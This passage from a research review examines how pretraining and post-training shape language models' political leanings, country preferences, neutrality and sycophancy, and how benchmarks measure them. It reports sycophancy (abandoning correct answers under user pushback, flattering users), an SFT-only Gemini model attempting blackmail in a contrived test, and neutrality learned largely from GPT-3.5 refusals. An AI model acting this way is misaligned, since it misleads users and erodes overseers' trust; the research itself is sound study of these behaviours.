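However, the preference mostly disappeared from Qwen's choices when the researchers let it write a sentence or two of explanation before answering. On a scale from −1 (always against China) to +1 (always for China), its choices averaged +0.03. The probabilities behind those choices still favored China, but at +0.84 instead of +2.91. So the +2.91 figure describes the model's probabilities for a one-letter answer better than what a user would read.

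The language of the prompt also affected the scores. Mistral shifted the most, from −1.46 for France in English to +0.45 in French. This shift is hard to interpret because Mistral gave the permitted answers 9% of the probability in English and 60% in French. In Bladon and Bent's table, five of the other six chat models also favor France when prompted in French, and Gemma does so more strongly, at +0.57, although they call Mistral's result the only case of a chat model favoring France.

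Prompting in Chinese shifted the answers of five of the seven chat models toward China. The base models shifted by a similar amount on average, so post-training may not be the cause. Qwen shifted away from China, from +2.91 in English to +1.92 in Chinese.

### Are "the humans" responsible?

The title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* goes beyond the evidence. Comparing a matched pair of models can't show which part of post-training caused the change. Bladon and Bent acknowledge this, and that they can't tell whether the change was a deliberate policy or a side effect. They also can't rule out that post-training only made an existing preference visible to their test.

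The models that Ryan and colleagues studied provide some evidence against the claim, if "the humans" means the people who rate answers. GPT-4 supplied the preference judgments for three of the four finished chat models, and all three still moved toward US opinion. Human raters may have influenced these models indirectly, through OpenAI's training of GPT-4, but the developers didn't need any raters of their own.

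Training can also shift a model's opinions without a preference stage or any ratings of its answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and used SFT alone to train copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on different mixtures of the two parties' answers. On reworded versions of the questions, the share of answers that matched those of most Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the mixture. The training data were people's survey opinions, so it makes little sense here to ask whether the humans or the data were responsible for the shift.

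The claim is more plausible but much less specific if "the humans" means everyone who makes decisions about post-training. Developers also choose the pretraining text. The defensible version of the claim is that most of the country preferences became measurable on this test only after post-training.

### When neutral is one of the options

Questions that allow only two answers can't show whether post-training makes a model more neutral. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) let models avoid taking sides. They collected 4,600 posts on X by politicians in 23 countries. For each post, a model identified the politician's position and then chose "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "not sure". The researchers worded the question in five ways.

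They compared three matched pairs. Agreement in this table is how consistent a model's answers were across the five wordings:

| Model | Neutral answers, base → chat | Agreement, all answers | Agreement, only "support" and "oppose" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% → 22.1% | 60.8% → 49.5% | 67.8% → 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 11.4% | 56.9% → 61.7% | 70.1% → 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% → 16.2% | 56.5% → 54.2% | 63.0% → 70.3% |

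All three chat models chose "neutral" more often than their base models did. Consistency rose for Llama, fell sharply for Gemma and fell slightly for Qwen. Leaving out the "neutral" and "not sure" answers removes the declines, so Gemma became less consistent mainly because it switched between taking a side and staying neutral. The chat models probably didn't become more likely to contradict themselves outright.

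Even with a neutral option, these chat models stayed neutral on fewer than a quarter of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B chose "neutral" only 11.4% of the time, although Tam found it very even-handed about abortion when it finished a sentence in its own words. The posts may explain part of the difference, because it is easier to support a politician who condemns violence than to take a side on abortion. The answer format probably matters too. Chat models should count as neutral only if they stay neutral in more than one format, and Osman and colleagues found that few neutral answers stayed neutral across formats.

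Some models also tend to agree with whatever they are shown. DictaLM, a model from Israel, never opposed any political group's posts in the five countries for which the researchers report results. A model like this would appear to share the politics of whichever side's posts it was tested on, so the habit is visible only when the test includes posts from both sides.

### Whose opinions reward models prefer

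If preference training changes a model's opinions, the new opinions might come from the reward model. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested this by applying OpinionQA to seven open reward models. Reward models score answers instead of writing them, so Elle had each model score every possible answer to each question, then converted the scores into a probability distribution.

The reward models differed a lot in how well they matched people's opinions overall, but they ranked groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They matched people with very strong political views and members of some religious groups less well. Describing a group in the prompt barely shifted the scores toward that group's opinions.

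This is nearly the opposite of the liberal, well-educated profile that Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's feedback-trained models. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the reward models came from different developers, but they don't support the simple explanation that chat models get liberal opinions from reward models.

The reward models' certainty may also distort this ranking. Rewards have no natural scale, and a reward model whose scores are close together produces a nearly even spread of answers. That spread will match the most internally divided groups best and politically committed groups badly. The shared ranking could therefore reflect how united each group is more than which opinions the reward models prefer.

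A reward model's preferences also don't always reach the chat model. Ryan and colleagues had the Starling reward model score answers to "Where are you from?", and it gave higher scores to English-speaking Western countries than to countries in the Middle East and Africa. On 554 Reddit questions about countries, it rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States on average. The chat model trained with it didn't show this bias.

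The reward model's preference between countries will have little effect on the chat model if few training prompts lead the chat model to compare them. Christian and colleagues found that reward models can also inherit leanings from the base models they are built on, so even a preference that does affect the chat model may not have come from the raters.

### The case against forced choice

Many researchers doubt that questionnaires measure a model's opinions at all. Their main complaint is that forced-choice questions make a model pick from a fixed list, which often leaves out the answer it would otherwise give. For example, a chatbot asked about abortion might describe both sides, but a questionnaire that offers only "agree" and "disagree" can't record that answer.

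Scoring a model by the probabilities of its answer letters produces a choice even when the model doesn't make one. Suppose a chat model gives "A" a probability of 8% and "B" 1%, and would otherwise begin with something like "This is a complex issue". The score uses only the 8% and the 1%, so the log-odds are +2.1, which looks like a strong preference. Mistral's chat model was in roughly this situation in English, with 9% of its probability on the two letters. OpinionQA has the same weakness. It records how often models choose the "refused" option, which was as little as 1% to 2% of the time for feedback-trained models, but no answer letter covers a response that begins with an explanation.

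Small differences in format can reverse a finding. Yi's chat model often starts its answer with an opening bracket. When Bladon and Bent scored only the two answer letters, post-training seemed to have moved the model toward China. They then supplied the bracket themselves, after which the model gave nearly all its probability to the two letters and the measured shift was away from China. Without this correction, they would have reported that all seven developers' models moved in the expected direction.

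How a question is asked also affects the answer. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, asks how strongly people agree with 62 statements and turns the answers into a social score and an economic score. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Röttger and colleagues (2024), who found that models gave different answers when forced to choose than when they could answer freely, and that slight rewording also changed the answers.

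Kamal and colleagues confirmed that the prompt affects scores, then fine-tuned four chat models on eight datasets, four with political content and four with neutral content such as scientific papers. The neutral data significantly changed the social score in 15 of 16 comparisons, and the political data did so in 13. Each kind of data significantly changed the economic score in 11 of 16. Neutral text shouldn't change political views much, so a shift in a model's score after fine-tuning is not good evidence that it learned new politics.

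Their result is limited because it counts significant changes without considering their size, and compares political text with neutral text rather than left-wing with right-wing text. When the training data has a clear political direction, questionnaires seem to detect it. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) used OpinionQA on fine-tuned models and found that training on right-leaning data removed their lean toward Democrats, while left-leaning data strengthened it. Questionnaire scores therefore respond to political content, but also to other things, and a single score doesn't show which of them caused it.

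Base models often don't answer survey questions, because the most likely continuation may be another question or a comment from a made-up forum user. In one test by Dierking and colleagues, a base model picked the response that matched a named group only 13% of the time. The model may have had less information about the groups than a chat model has, or it may just not have followed the task.

A base model can also appear neutral without having a balanced view. If it always picks option A, whichever country that is, averaging over both orders gives a score of exactly 0. A base model with strong views in both directions could get the same score. Qwen's base model gave 99.8% of its probability to the permitted letters, so it was answering in the right format, but this doesn't show that the content of the dispute affected its answers.

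These problems have partial remedies. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompts and a different option order, and their conclusions held. Offering a neutral option and letting the model write before it chooses also help.

However, reasoning before answering doesn't change scores in a consistent direction. Liu and colleagues found that models that answered directly were more one-sided than their training data, and that reasoning brought them close to the mixture in the data. Bladon and Bent found that reasoning weakened Qwen's preference but strengthened Gemma's, from −1.01 to −4.65. There may be no single format that shows a model's "true" opinion, so it is safer to trust results that several formats share.

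### Which findings survive a change of format

The narrowing of answers is the best-supported finding. It appears in both multiple-choice and free-text answers, and in both old and new models. The evidence for an increase in neutral answers is promising, but it comes from three pairs of base and chat models and one kind of task.

The evidence that chat models lean left on US politics is also fairly strong. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used role-play instead of a questionnaire. Models went through 20 scenarios, such as a dispute over forming a union at work, that put increasing pressure on them to take a position. Three other models graded the values in their responses from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven of the eight models scored between 25 and 39. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, scored −8, which was not significantly different from 0.

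The graders gave a deliberately balanced response a score of 15.5, so the scale is off-center. Relative to that score, the seven models still lean left, but by less than their raw scores indicate.

It is much less clear that post-training causes this lean. In *PoliticsBench*, a Qwen model labeled as base scored 25.7 and the instruction-tuned one 26.1. This is only modest evidence that the lean comes from pretraining, because a base model that can play a role through several rounds may well have seen instruction data already. Before Dierking and colleagues did any training of their own, their base model gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the political survey questions tested. That also suggests the lean comes from pretraining, although this is the model that did so badly at matching responses to groups.

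*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measures how unexpected the texts of different parties are to language models. This method needs no answers from the models and works equally well for base and chat models. Across ten models and 37 languages, the texts of far-right and nationalist parties were more unexpected than those of social-democratic parties. Base and instruction-tuned versions gave very similar results, and Lerner and Yvon conclude that the pattern comes from pretraining.

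A model can assign a text low probability because its training data contained few like it, so low probability is not the same as disagreement. Post-training could change which side a model's answers favor while barely changing the probability it assigns to each party's language. The finding therefore doesn't refute Bladon and Bent's results, which in any case concern countries rather than parties. But it does make it risky to assume that base models start out neutral and that any lean in a chat model came from post-training.

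The claim that models come to favor their developer's home region is the least secure. It holds for Qwen 2.5 when the wording changes, but hardly at all when Qwen explains itself before answering. The other six pairs are too few and too varied to establish a rule. Bladon and Bent suggest repeating the test on models with a saved checkpoint after each stage of training, which would show when a preference first appears.

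## Tracing opinions and sycophancy through each training stage

Comparing a base model with its finished chat model gives only the net change, which can hide large changes in between. Yang and colleagues tested saved checkpoints of SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, to see how often it dropped a correct answer when a user argued against it. The rate fell from 65.9% in the base model to 24.5% during midtraining, rose to 53.4% with SFT, and ended at 42.6% in the finished model.

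Comparing checkpoints gives better evidence of when a trait changed than of why. A new stage usually changes both the data and the training method, and it starts from a model already shaped by earlier stages. The most informative studies therefore compare checkpoints and also vary the data.

### Measuring stance during training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran the post-training themselves, so they could save checkpoints within each stage as well as between stages. They started from four base models, two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen3.

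The researchers tested the checkpoints on 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The questions came from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots. Each model gave five open-ended answers to every question instead of choosing from fixed options. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The researchers checked 100 of these judgments by hand and found 92% agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for about 93% of 25,000 answers.

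They report changes in the average probability of each stance, so +0.38 means roughly 38 more answers with that stance in every 100. They also report how far into a stage the stance neared its highest or lowest level. "Support" refers to the named topic, not to a political side, so a model that favors both immigration and the death penalty scores high on both.

### SFT passes on another chatbot's manner

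Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the base models on either WildChat, a set of chatbot conversations, or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from a small number of human examples.

On immigration, WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's neutral answers by 0.38, and the model reached that level within the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the same model's neutral answers by only 0.01 and its supportive answers by 0.15.

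These changes follow the stances in the training data, as expected from the SFT objective. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

The neutrality in WildChat came largely from GPT-3.5, the earlier chatbot that had answered the users. When Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral examples, they found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. The stance label counts both as neutral. The new models probably learned much of their neutrality from GPT-3.5's refusals. Neither WildChat nor Alpaca was designed to teach a stance on immigration.

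### Preference training can change stance if the pairs do

The researchers then trained these models on two standard collections of preference pairs, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model and aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers.

They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift", which is a little too strong. On UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20. Both are larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that they present as a notable effect of SFT on Alpaca. Neutral answers also fell in all nine UltraFeedback comparisons they tabulate, by 0.05 to 0.24. The changes are modest, but they are mostly in the same direction.

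They attribute the small effects to the small value gap in these datasets, where most pairs differ in length, tone or style. To test this, they had Qwen2.5 72B write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting the topic and one opposing it. They trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones.

The table gives the changes on immigration for Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat. The UltraFeedback column appears to come from the same starting model.

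| Method | Support, after UltraFeedback | Support, after pairs favoring support | Opposition, after pairs favoring opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.02 |

The main text of *Value Drifts* reports the +0.46 as a gain in support, but the full results in its appendix show a gain in opposition.

DPO hardly changed support with ordinary pairs but changed it a great deal when the two answers in a pair disagreed, as the value-gap explanation predicts. The other two methods fit that explanation less well, because both raised support more with UltraFeedback than with pairs designed to raise it. UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs, so longer training may be the reason.

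On abortion, the same model gave neutral answers at least 86% of the time before DPO, which then raised support by 0.84 or opposition by 0.90, depending on which answers it rewarded. This result doesn't fit Bhatia and colleagues' description of DPO as strengthening the views a model already has and only partly installing new ones. Racism was the only topic on which training toward support failed outright, with supportive answers falling by 0.07.

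The differences between methods are harder to interpret. The researchers trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so each DPO step could change the model much more. They attribute SimPO's small effect to its fixed margin, yet changing the margin made little difference. The learning rate could explain the result just as well.

PPO's apparently small effect on stances also depends on the earlier SFT data. When Bhatia and colleagues started from the Alpaca-trained Llama 3 3B and rewarded opposition, PPO raised opposition by 0.37 on immigration and by 0.54 on progressive economic policy. It raised opposition more than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics. The researchers attribute PPO's small effects to the KL penalty, and when they weakened it, the WildChat-trained model's stances changed more. But the penalty alone doesn't explain why the Alpaca-trained model changed so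 much further. Another possible reason is that PPO can only reward answers the model writes during training, and the WildChat-trained model rarely wrote opposing ones. The larger effect after Alpaca training is shown for only one model, because the appendix lists identical changes for an Alpaca-trained Qwen3 4B, which looks like a copying error.

So the finding that SFT sets a model's values and preference training leaves them alone describes common datasets better than it describes the methods.

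### Three kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy is harder to trace than stance because researchers use the word for different behaviors. Yang and colleagues used three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model drops a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after a rebuttal. Perez and colleagues' opinion test gives the model a short biography of a user with a stated view and measures how often the model sides with the user. A score of 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures how much a model protects the user's self-image, for example by comforting them, avoiding direct advice or accepting a doubtful premise.

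| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
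| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. In every case, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was at least 92% of the score after preference training.

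The benchmarks give different results for the earlier step from the base model to the SFT checkpoint. Yielding to rebuttals fell in all three models, while flattery and agreement with opinions rose. The fall in yielding came from the mathematics questions. Tülu 3's rate dropped from 54.6% to 27.6% on mathematics but rose from 61.2% to 79.6% on medicine. SmolLM3 shows the same split, and Olmo 3 barely changed on medicine. This may be because post-trained models are better at checking a sum than a medical claim.

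The rise in flattery is large, but poor answers from the base models make its exact size uncertain. When users asked for advice, Olmo 3's base model emotionally validated them in 26.4% of its answers, or 47.1% if only coherent and relevant answers count. The SFT checkpoint did so in 83.9% of its answers, compared with 19.3% for people answering the same questions.

The ELEPHANT average also leaves out some of the clearest effects of preference training. On forum posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong, DPO raised the share of answers that avoided direct guidance from 65.8% to 83.9% for Olmo 3, and from 67.2% to 82.8% for Tülu 3. It also lowered the share of Olmo 3's answers that accepted the poster's framing, from 87.7% to 70.5%. A single sycophancy score can't show that Olmo 3 became both more evasive and more critical.

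Olmo 3's opinion score rose most in the last stage, RLVR, from 81.8% to 93.5%. On political questions alone, it rose from 75.2% to 93.0%. Another language model grades the chat answers in this stage, and the score could have risen because those grades favor agreement. Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Did raters teach models to flatter?

The older explanation is that people like agreement and reward models learn this preference from their ratings. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and selecting for high reward sometimes led to less truthful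 answers.

Sharma and colleagues said only that human judgments were likely part of the cause of sycophancy, a more careful claim than many later summaries of their work make. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows that claim further. It rechecked three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid, and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. However, ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

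The results for open models don't rule out an influence from raters. Once SFT has made a model agreeable, preference data that favor agreement can't make it much more agreeable. Raters may also have influenced the SFT data through the chat models that wrote many of the example answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this indirect influence.

They also base their argument on the amount of data. Olmo 3 was trained on about 17 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training, and the average example was similarly sycophantic in both, according to a measure of the model's internal activity. This is weaker evidence than their benchmark results because preference training uses the difference between two answers, so a small set of pairs can have a large effect even if neither answer looks sycophantic.

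### Neutral-looking pairs that teach a model to give in

That seems to have happened in Olmo 3. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked the 7-billion-parameter model 1,000 general-knowledge questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same through RLVR.

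The cause was mostly the pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. In the same test, the larger Qwen model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels to make the smaller model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

They repeated the experiment with 15 pairings of models from three families. The trained model became more sycophantic as the ratio of the preferred model's sycophancy to the rejected model's rose, and this ratio accounted for about 76% of the variation in the results. SFT on the preferred answers alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO. Six other methods that contrast better and worse answers raised it at least as much as DPO.

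The pairs looked harmless. Only 4% of the dataset was multi-turn conversations. Just 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model abandoning a correct answer. It isn't clear which features of the text carry the trait, but the swapped labels are strong evidence that the contrast between the two models causes it.

### Why two studies of the same model disagree

Yang and colleagues found that Olmo 3's yielding rose by only 3.3 points at the DPO stage, compared with about 20 in Blank and colleagues' test. But both studies found an increase for Olmo 3 and a decrease for Tülu 3, whose preference pairs came from a wider mix of models. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on pairs from the two Qwen models, its yielding rate also more than doubled.

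*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason for the difference in size. The researchers tested 13 checkpoints from five model families separately for deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and for giving in when the user objects to an answer the model has already given.

They also separate how much a claim shifts a model from how strongly the model favored its answer beforehand. Suppose a base model favors the right answer over a wrong one by 1 in log-odds (about 2.7 to 1), and the chat model favors it by 4 (about 55 to 1). A claim that shifts both by 2 toward the wrong answer changes the base model's answer but not the chat model's. The chat model looks less sycophantic, although the claim shifted it just as much.

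With this correction, every base model already deferred to claims. Like their chat versions, they all gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes related work on the earlier OLMo 2, which began responding to suggested answers within the first few billion tokens of pretraining.

When a user simply objected to an answer during a conversation, base models mostly kept it, while every post-trained checkpoint dropped its answer more often than its base model did, however certain it had been. When the user named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up answers they had been certain of about as readily as uncertain ones, which looks more like obedience than a response to evidence. The base model results call for caution, because a model that only continues text may not treat an objection as something it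 has to answer.

SycEval mixes the two behaviors. Its rebuttals give a wrong answer, often backed by invented expertise or a made-up citation, and half of them appear before the question instead of after the model's answer. Base models already defer to such claims, so their scores start high and later stages have less room to raise them. Scores on Blank and colleagues' test start low and reflect only yielding during a conversation, so the test is better at detecting what DPO adds.

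Other work on the Olmo models supports the view that the data in a training stage matter more than the stage's name. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that a measure of agreement with the user's stated stance rose from +19 to +42 at the DPO stage of Olmo 3.1 32B. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that the same model began to favor harmless options at DPO. Olmo 3 32B Think also went through DPO but didn't acquire this preference. Its DPO pairs compared strong and weak reasoning, while the Instruct model's pairs compared chat answers.

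### Gemini without its later training

The open models in these studies are small, but some evidence comes from much larger ones. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the usual SFT, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through the later stages.

The tests covered choices in ethical dilemmas, harmful and harmless requests, cheating on a programming task, and 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly on all of them, which surprised the researchers. They conclude that pretraining and SFT together seem to cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant behavior.

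The paper warns against applying the result to other model families and says it may change in future versions of Gemini. It also says that many of the behaviors the automatic graders flagged in the user data were probably false alarms. The tests were about safety, so they are only indirect evidence about political opinions.

The design also doesn't rule out an indirect effect of reinforcement learning. Similar scores show that SFT is enough to produce these behaviors, but the behaviors could have started in an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning, if that model wrote the SFT answers. The same team points out that once a model has acquired a behavior, for example through reinforcement learning, that behavior is easier to pass on to later models.

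### Why removing bad examples often fails

Google DeepMind found that even when SFT causes a trait, deleting the examples that show it often works poorly as a remedy. It investigated three odd behaviors in SFT-only Gemini. The model sometimes denied that the year was 2026, attempted blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong.

The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only which model wrote the answers. Blackmail and doubts about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not with the original Olmo answers, which the Chinese models QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. For these two habits, the model that wrote the answers mattered more than the prompts.

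They then changed only small parts of the data. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with those from the Olmo data removed the doubts about the date, but deleting the prompts barely helped. Likewise, replacing the answers to 540 prompts that led to role-play removed the blackmail, but deleting those prompts barely helped. When examples of a behavior are deleted, the model apparently infers a similar behavior from the rest of the data, whereas replacement answers give it a different behavior to learn.

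The third habit, distress, didn't follow this pattern, so one explanation won't cover every trait. Distress fell when Gemini was trained on Olmo's prompts, and it made little difference who wrote the answers.

Blank and colleagues had similar trouble with preference data. They tried to find and remove the pairs responsible for sycophancy, but removing up to 60,000 of them had only a weak effect. Neither group tested this, but if political stance works the same way, deleting the refusals from WildChat would change a model less than replacing them with balanced answers.

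### The politics of the training data

To trace political opinions, researchers can also examine the training data directly. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
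|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci Instruct SFT | Olmo 3 SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci Instruct DPO | Olmo 3 preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

In every dataset Ceron and colleagues studied, political text is a small share and left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones. Post-training data contain less political text than pretraining data, but that text is more one-sided. One plausible reason is that chat models with a left-leaning default wrote many of the answers in the post-training data, though the study didn't test this.

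In a test on news articles, the classifier correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance toward left-leaning text may be larger. When the researchers did a separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets, they also found more left-leaning text in the three pretraining datasets they checked.

They then compared the data with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. The models responded to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, with many rewordings and repeated samples. The correlation between the stances in the data and Olmo 3's stances was about 0.92 for the base model, 0.96 after SFT and 0.93 after DPO. The base model already leaned in the same direction as the later checkpoints, though less strongly. Bladon and Bent found most base models close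 to neutral, but they asked about disputes between countries, so a lean on domestic policy doesn't contradict their result.

These correlations are high, but they can't show which dataset gave the model its opinions. Each is based on only eight issues, and all six datasets lean the same way on every issue. The stances in the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at an average of 0.96. Olmo 3's opinions would therefore probably match text it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own training data. The ratio for the DPO data is also a poor measure of DPO's effect on the model's opinions, because that effect depends on whether the preferred answers lean further left than the rejected ones.

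## Swapping base models and training data

Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining and later data by choosing which base models to train on which datasets. In the simplest factorial design, they train two base models, A and B, on each of two datasets, 1 and 2, which gives four chat models (A1, A2, B1 and B2). A trait determined by the later data will be similar in models that share a dataset, such as A1 and B1, while a trait determined by pretraining will be similar in models that share a base, such as A1 and A2. A dataset may also affect the two base models differently, which is called an interaction, and then neither grouping fits well.

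Whether pretraining or fine-tuning data seems to matter more depends on which models and datasets the researchers choose. Pretraining would seem to explain almost all the differences if the datasets were nearly identical, as would the fine-tuning data if the base models were.

### OLMo and T5 trade datasets

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) call this design cross-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They used OLMo 7B, a forerunner of Olmo 3, and T5 11B, an older Google model. OLMo is usually fine-tuned on Tülu 2, which consists mainly of conversations between users and assistants. T5 is usually fine-tuned on Flan, which presents examples from more than 1,000 language tasks as single questions with answers. They trained each base model on each dataset three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of the weights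 that training adds.

They tested the resulting 12 models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. Each test compares a neutral prompt with one that includes something irrelevant. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked the model how much testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure, either directly or after first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model shifted the way people typically do, and 0 means no consistent shift.

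Here are the average scores for four of the biases:

| Bias | OLMo + Tülu 2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tülu 2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (accepting valid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable) | −0.20 | −0.23 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Framing effect (reacting to how a choice is worded) | +0.52 | +0.47 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Information bias (seeking information that can't affect the decision) | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.04 | +0.45 |
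| In-group bias (favoring one's own group) | +0.14 | +0.31 | +0.49 | +0.19 |

The first two biases depend much more on the base model than on the dataset. The other two seem to depend more on which base model is paired with which dataset. Only T5 trained on Flan shows a clear information bias, and replacing Tülu 2 with Flan raised OLMo's in-group bias but lowered T5's.

Itzhak and colleagues compared the models on all 32 biases at once by measuring the distances between their bias vectors, the lists of each model's scores. They grouped the models by base model or by dataset and calculated silhouette scores, which measure how much closer a model is to its own group than to the other one. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the model is equally close to both. They also ran K-means, an algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without using information about how they were trained.

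| Grouping | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per test scenario | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| By K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 1.203 | 1.334 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The distances are for the version with one score per bias. Grouping by base model worked better than grouping by dataset on every measure. On the scenario scores, K-means clustering without labels put all but two models in the group for their base model.

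However, a silhouette score of 0.1 is low, which means the groups overlap a lot. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, and models with the same dataset were only about 4% closer. Grouping by dataset was also significantly better than chance on the scenario scores. The base model mattered more in this experiment, but the researchers understate the dataset's effect when they call it "minor adjustments".

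They repeated the analysis on six models that other groups had made from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using either Tülu 2 or ShareGPT, another collection of chatbot conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 for grouping by base model and 0.014 for grouping by dataset. This is encouraging but weak support, because six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even if the split by base model scored highest of the ten, that would happen by chance one time in ten.

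### Chance differences between training runs

Some bias scores varied widely when only the random seed changed. Three runs of OLMo fine-tuned on Tülu 2 scored −0.03, −0.68 and +0.10 for negativity bias, the tendency to give more weight to bad news. Three runs of T5 fine-tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and +0.67 for in-group bias. By contrast, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.01 or less for each combination of model and dataset.

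Across all 32 biases, the standard deviation between seeds averages roughly 0.08 to 0.13, depending on the model and data. Itzhak and colleagues treat most scores below about 0.09 as indistinguishable from zero, so the average variation between seeds is about as large as the smallest score they count as a bias.

The random seed also affects safety test results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared models that differed only in their seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another.

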